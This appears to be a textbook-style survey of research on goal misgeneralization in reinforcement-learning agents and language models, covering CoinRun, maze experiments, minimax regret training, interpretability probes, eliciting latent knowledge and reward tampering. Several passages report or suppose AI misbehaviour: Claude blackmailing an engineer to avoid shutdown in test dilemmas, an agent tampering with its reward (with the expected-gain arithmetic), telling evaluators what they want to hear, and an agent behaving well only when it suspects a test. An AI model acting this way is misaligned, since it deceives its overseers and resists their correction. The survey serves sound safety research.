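*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Software generates the levels, so the agent can't memorize a route. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was placed at random, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

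Moving the coin is an imperfect conflict test because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, whose score indicates how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

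Langosco and colleagues also varied the percentage of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, which would also explain the original result. To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward during training and so guides what the policy learns. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same training had therefore produced different proxies for the coin in the policy and the critic.

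Three other environments gave similar results:

| Environment | During training | During the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a colored line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

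Like the images of cats with elephant skin, the maze with the line has no correct answer until somebody decides which property mattered, in this case color or shape. In the game with chests, the two goals, collecting keys and opening chests, were never perfectly correlated. Collecting keys is a good strategy while they are scarce, because they open chests, but the agent kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use.

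### A wrong goal or a lost ability

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may also simply stop functioning. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as **goal misgeneralization** only if the agent earns little reward while still acting capably, as though it were maximizing a different reward. To make "as though" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that an "agent" produced it by pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is that a "device" produced it by following some fixed rule *d*:

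*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone sees the path. If the reward is low and *p*<sub>agent</sub> is larger on average, the failure is one of goals. In a small grid world, the calculation gave paths that led reliably to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, and gave paths from a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere about 7%. In larger environments the sums can't be computed, and nobody has a convincing way to set the weights.

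*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022; not the group that studied simplicity bias) defines goal misgeneralization in a way that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model meets the definition if its behavior in a new setting fits some other goal and not the intended one, even though a little further tuning would make it do the intended task well there. One agent in the paper learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and collected penalties, which is a failure of goals.

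The two failures call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a policy that plans with a faulty model of how the world works will do better if developers improve that model. But if its model of what is rewarding is faulty, better knowledge of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Shah and colleagues also give an example without a game or rewards. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not learned to always ask two questions. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt said to answer once all the values were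 known. Because every example contained unknowns, the examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question.

The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so it does not distinguish a model that has the goal "always ask at least once" from one that just has a habit of replying with a question.

### Training against the worst case

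A few levels with a randomly placed coin were enough in CoinRun, but a developer may not know which situations to include. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a training method that searches for them. It uses a policy's regret, the amount by which its expected return *V* on a level ℓ falls short of the best possible:

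regret(π, ℓ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′, ℓ) − *V*(π, ℓ)

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, and reaching it is worth 1. A policy that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, if levels that distinguish the goals make up at most a fraction ε of the training mix, and training can stop within ε of the best average, then some policy within that tolerance will pursue the proxy in every new level.

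Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the policy's maximum regret while an adversary chooses the levels. The corner-seeking policy has a regret of up to 1 when the adversary moves the cheese, so it is no longer nearly optimal. This provably works because a policy that can see the level could in principle be optimal on every level, which makes the smallest achievable maximum regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels it meets later.

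Group distributionally robust optimization also minimizes a worst case, but it needs labeled groups, whereas the adversary finds the difficult levels itself. Using regret instead of return prevents the adversary from choosing impossible levels, because every policy gets zero return on them and so has zero regret.

The experiments used three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in one corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training avoided goal misgeneralization only when about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. The best method stores levels with high regret and makes edited copies of them. With exact regret values, which the researchers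 calculated by solving each level, it worked in all three worlds even when one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

In practice, the exact best possible return is rarely known. When the same method had to estimate it from the agent's own past results, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. If an agent has never scored well on a level, its past results don't show that a better score is possible. The proof also assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. When the original mix contained no such levels, the method worked only if its edits could create them. In the cow example, these assumptions would mean that someone can photograph cows on sand and knows to label them as cows.

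### What two-stage training leaves behind

Developers train many systems in several stages, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether the sequence of stages predicts what an agent will pursue in new situations. Brown and Young trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage in which the goal was one of eight objects. They then placed each of the 108 agents in 276 kinds of environment, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs. Some objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained on.

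Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and predicted choices from the difference:

*P*(*A* before *B*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score(*A*) − score(*B*))</sup>)

If *A* beats *B* 73% of the time and *B* beats *C* 73% of the time, *A* should beat *C* 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favored object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

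Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, color had more influence, although those agents were also convolutional networks trained with the same algorithm. As with shape and texture in photographs, the outcome probably depends on the particular colors and shapes and on how they appear in the image, so neither result shows a general preference.

Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second. A feature common to both stages gained value, and the new goal's other feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed target. If the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross then already has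 a value of 2, so training on it in the second stage adds only 2 more, split equally between "black" and "cross". "Cross" ends at 3 and "black" at 1. The agent values the red cross at 5 and the black cross at 4, so it prefers its old goal to the new one.

The full model lets some features be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages after being fitted only to agents trained in one. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a little of the variation. All the agents had the same architecture and were trained in mazes, each with only one random seed.

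### Training on cases that resemble the test

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on examples of good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses misbehavior by Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model finds out that a company is about to shut it down and has a chance to blackmail an engineer. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

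| Additional training data | Amount | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data with reasoning, in a larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

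Training on cases like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate automated audits. In those training cases, behaving well in general and behaving well only in this kind of story require the same actions, so a good score on similar stories can't show which the model has learned. The advice data is very different from the test because the user, not the model, has to decide what to do. Training on it reduced misbehavior on the test just as much, and the resulting model also did best in an older version of the audit.

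This is good evidence that the advice data taught something more general, but it doesn't isolate the reason, because the datasets differ in subject, format and quality as well as in how closely they resemble the test. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so unfamiliar situations alone were not enough.

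Kutasov and colleagues also gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude, which made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave significantly more often. The dilemma was the same, so some of the good behavior depended on the name. The researchers suggest that with another name the model falls back on expectations about AI that it learned from earlier training text, including science fiction. They also stress that their tests and audits cover a limited set of situations, and that an agent with a perfect score could still act harmfully in others.

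### Recognition, pursuit and habit

An agent that runs past a coin may not recognize it in an unfamiliar place, or it may recognize the coin and pursue something else. It may also have no goal at all, only a habit of moving right that used to end at a coin. The behavior can be identical in all three cases, but internal evidence could separate them:

| Explanation | Activations | Effect of an intervention |
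|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't recognize the coin | Don't vary with the position of a coin in an unfamiliar place | Copying in activations from a coin it recognizes makes it go there |
| It recognizes the coin but pursues another target | Vary with the coin's position | Changing the encoded position of the other target redirects it |
| It follows a habit | May or may not vary with the coin's position | No change to an encoded target redirects it |

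In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) carried out part of this program on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, trained on mazes where the cheese was always within the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,200 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would do so. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to attract the agent. "It learned to go to the corner" is therefore too simple a description of this network.

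A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze and recorded how often the agent's most likely move changed at the point where it had to choose. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mostly by encoding the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

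The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track it.

These results suggest that the agent can at least sometimes recognize cheese away from the corner. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored the encoded cheese, as it often ignores real cheese there. This fits the second row of the table. As with the birds in Waterbirds, the network encodes and uses the cheese's position, but something else can outweigh it.

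However, the edits provide less evidence about motivation. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but editing them changes where the network represents the cheese, not how strongly cheese attracts the agent. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent seek cheese less, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more. To show a separate preference, an experimenter would need to change how the agent chooses between cheese and corner without changing how it represents their positions.

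*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes psychologists' standard test for the third explanation. An experimenter makes a rewarding outcome stop being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a rat's maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it had a goal, which it could combine with new knowledge, but if it keeps going there, it had a habit.

The coin test looks similar, but the rat finds out that the water has moved, whereas a policy with fixed weights may have no way to detect that reaching the end of the level is no longer rewarded. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence of a habit. The agent that followed a partner around the spheres is a better case, because its observations included the rewards it had just received, and it kept following the bad partner as the penalties accumulated. By the psychologists' standard this looks like a habit, though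 Shah and colleagues describe it as the goal of imitating the partner. It could still be a goal if the agent pursued imitation for its own sake, because the penalties don't make imitation any less successful.

An agent that reaches the corner of a maze it has never seen can't be repeating a fixed series of moves, but it may not represent the corner as a target either. A general tendency to move up and right wherever the walls allow might produce many of the same paths. Adding a direction computed from mazes with a higher top right corner drew the agent farther into the corner, which suggests the corner is a target. Subtracting that direction didn't make the agent less likely to go there, which is hard to explain if the direction simply encodes how strongly the target attracts the agent.

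### Maps inside a language-model agent

A language model that is mistaken about the world can also appear to have the wrong goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, navigate text mazes. They trained probes to decode the model's representation of each square's contents from its activations, and combined the results into maps. A nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. The maps were imprecise, but even in the largest mazes they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions on average.

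The researchers then checked whether each wrong move would have been right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% would have been. An agent that moves sensibly according to a wrong map has a recognition problem, so these moves aren't evidence that it was pursuing some other goal.

The figure probably overstates how many errors the maps explain. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right by chance. Across all moves, the model's choices agreed better with the real maze than with the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the maze. Agreement improved when the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal instead of only the most likely one.

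Another experiment suggests that the model also pursues keys, even when they are useless. The researchers put a key in mazes that had no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This behavior resembles that of the agent that hoarded keys, except that here the association would come from the model's training text.

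The experiments could not show that the model uses the map the probe reads. Copying activations from a maze with a moved goal changed the model's choices only when it was done in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe worked had no effect. The maze-solving network had a set of channels that was convenient to edit, but this model may hold the information in many places. The decoded map is therefore evidence of what the model encodes, but it is not yet evidence that the model's choices depend on it.

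### When the proxy is the evaluator's verdict

In the examples so far, an experimenter could separate the two properties by moving the coin or the cheese. This is harder when the proxy is the judgment of whoever gives the reward. Developers would like a capable model to report what it knows, including things they can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether feedback on the model's answers can ensure this.

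Their example is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct from examples labeled by an engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These answers differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it gives the answer it believes is most probable, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the evaluator would think best.

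They prove two results about agents that are "robustly capable", meaning that they choose the best available policy under every change to the environment that the result considers:

- **If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict,** every such agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 20 of 1,000 programs, always for the same reason. An agent that predicts the engineer's answers earns 1,000 points, and one that gives the correct answers earns 980, so the feedback favors the simulator.
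- **If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere,** training may produce either kind of agent. Both earn 1,000 points, and a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents has no reason to choose the honest one.

The second result follows because the training data doesn't distinguish between the two goals. It shows that no method of this kind is certain to produce an honest agent, but not that a dishonest agent is likely. Real training methods have learning biases, which could favor honesty if reporting a belief is simpler than modeling an engineer. These biases could equally favor the simulator, particularly in a language model that has learned what people tend to say from a lot of text.

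Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem in their proofs by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. Without these assumptions, honest answers would probably be harder to define and no easier to obtain. Real models also fall far short of being optimal under every change, so the first result doesn't mean that a few evaluator errors make every real model dishonest.

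The results concern feedback on behavior alone, so they may not apply to feedback on internal states. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* suggests that people could use interpretability to detect when an agent is planning to deceive them, and adjust its reward accordingly. But a probe for honesty is also a proxy, and may track compliance or likelihood instead. Shah and colleagues add that training against such tools might produce a model whose deception the tools can't detect.

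### The reward and what it stands for

An agent could even pursue the reward signal itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose a supervisor inspects a warehouse and types in a score between 0 and 1, which the agent receives as its reward. The agent could model the reward as depending on the state of the warehouse (a distal model) or on the number that arrives (a proximal model). Both models predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the number.

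The agent could test the distal model against the proximal one by changing the number it receives, which would be a decorrelation experiment. If a high number arrives while the warehouse is a mess, the distal model predicted wrongly. The proximal model can't fail this way, because the number that arrives is always the reward. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied people.

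The agent might try tampering because the expected gain can be much larger than the expected loss. Suppose it normally scores 0.8 per round, has 1,000 rounds left, and gives the proximal model a probability of 10%. If the distal model is right, the agent loses at most 0.8 by tampering for one round, so the expected loss is at most 0.72. If the proximal model is right, it can gain 0.2 in every round, or 200 in all, so the expected gain is 20.

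Cohen and colleagues say that the ambiguity arises "given a few assumptions". In the example, the agent has to take the proximal model seriously, plan many rounds ahead, and be able to change the number without losing much. Weakening any of these assumptions weakens the conclusion. An agent that cared only about the current round would leave the number alone, because changing it would gain 0.02 and lose 0.72. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of myopia as a remedy, along with others such as imitating people and avoiding risk, but they have concerns about all of them.

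A more basic objection is that a trained model may not optimize reward, a topic covered in Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Reward adjusts a network's weights during training, but the resulting policy need not contain any estimate of reward. The CoinRun agent keeps running right when nobody is rewarding it, and it has no models of the reward to compare. The objection is strong for agents like this one, but weaker for an agent that keeps learning and chooses its actions by predicting their rewards.

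*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Whether an agent learns the proximal goal would then depend on its learning biases and training data, as it does with the coin. Developers could test for the proximal goal by giving the agent a chance to change its score in a simulated warehouse. A coin-seeking agent has no reason to hide its goal, but Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that behaves well because it knows people would otherwise shut it down. Such an agent would leave the score alone whenever it suspected a test, so its behavior would match that of an agent with the intended goal.
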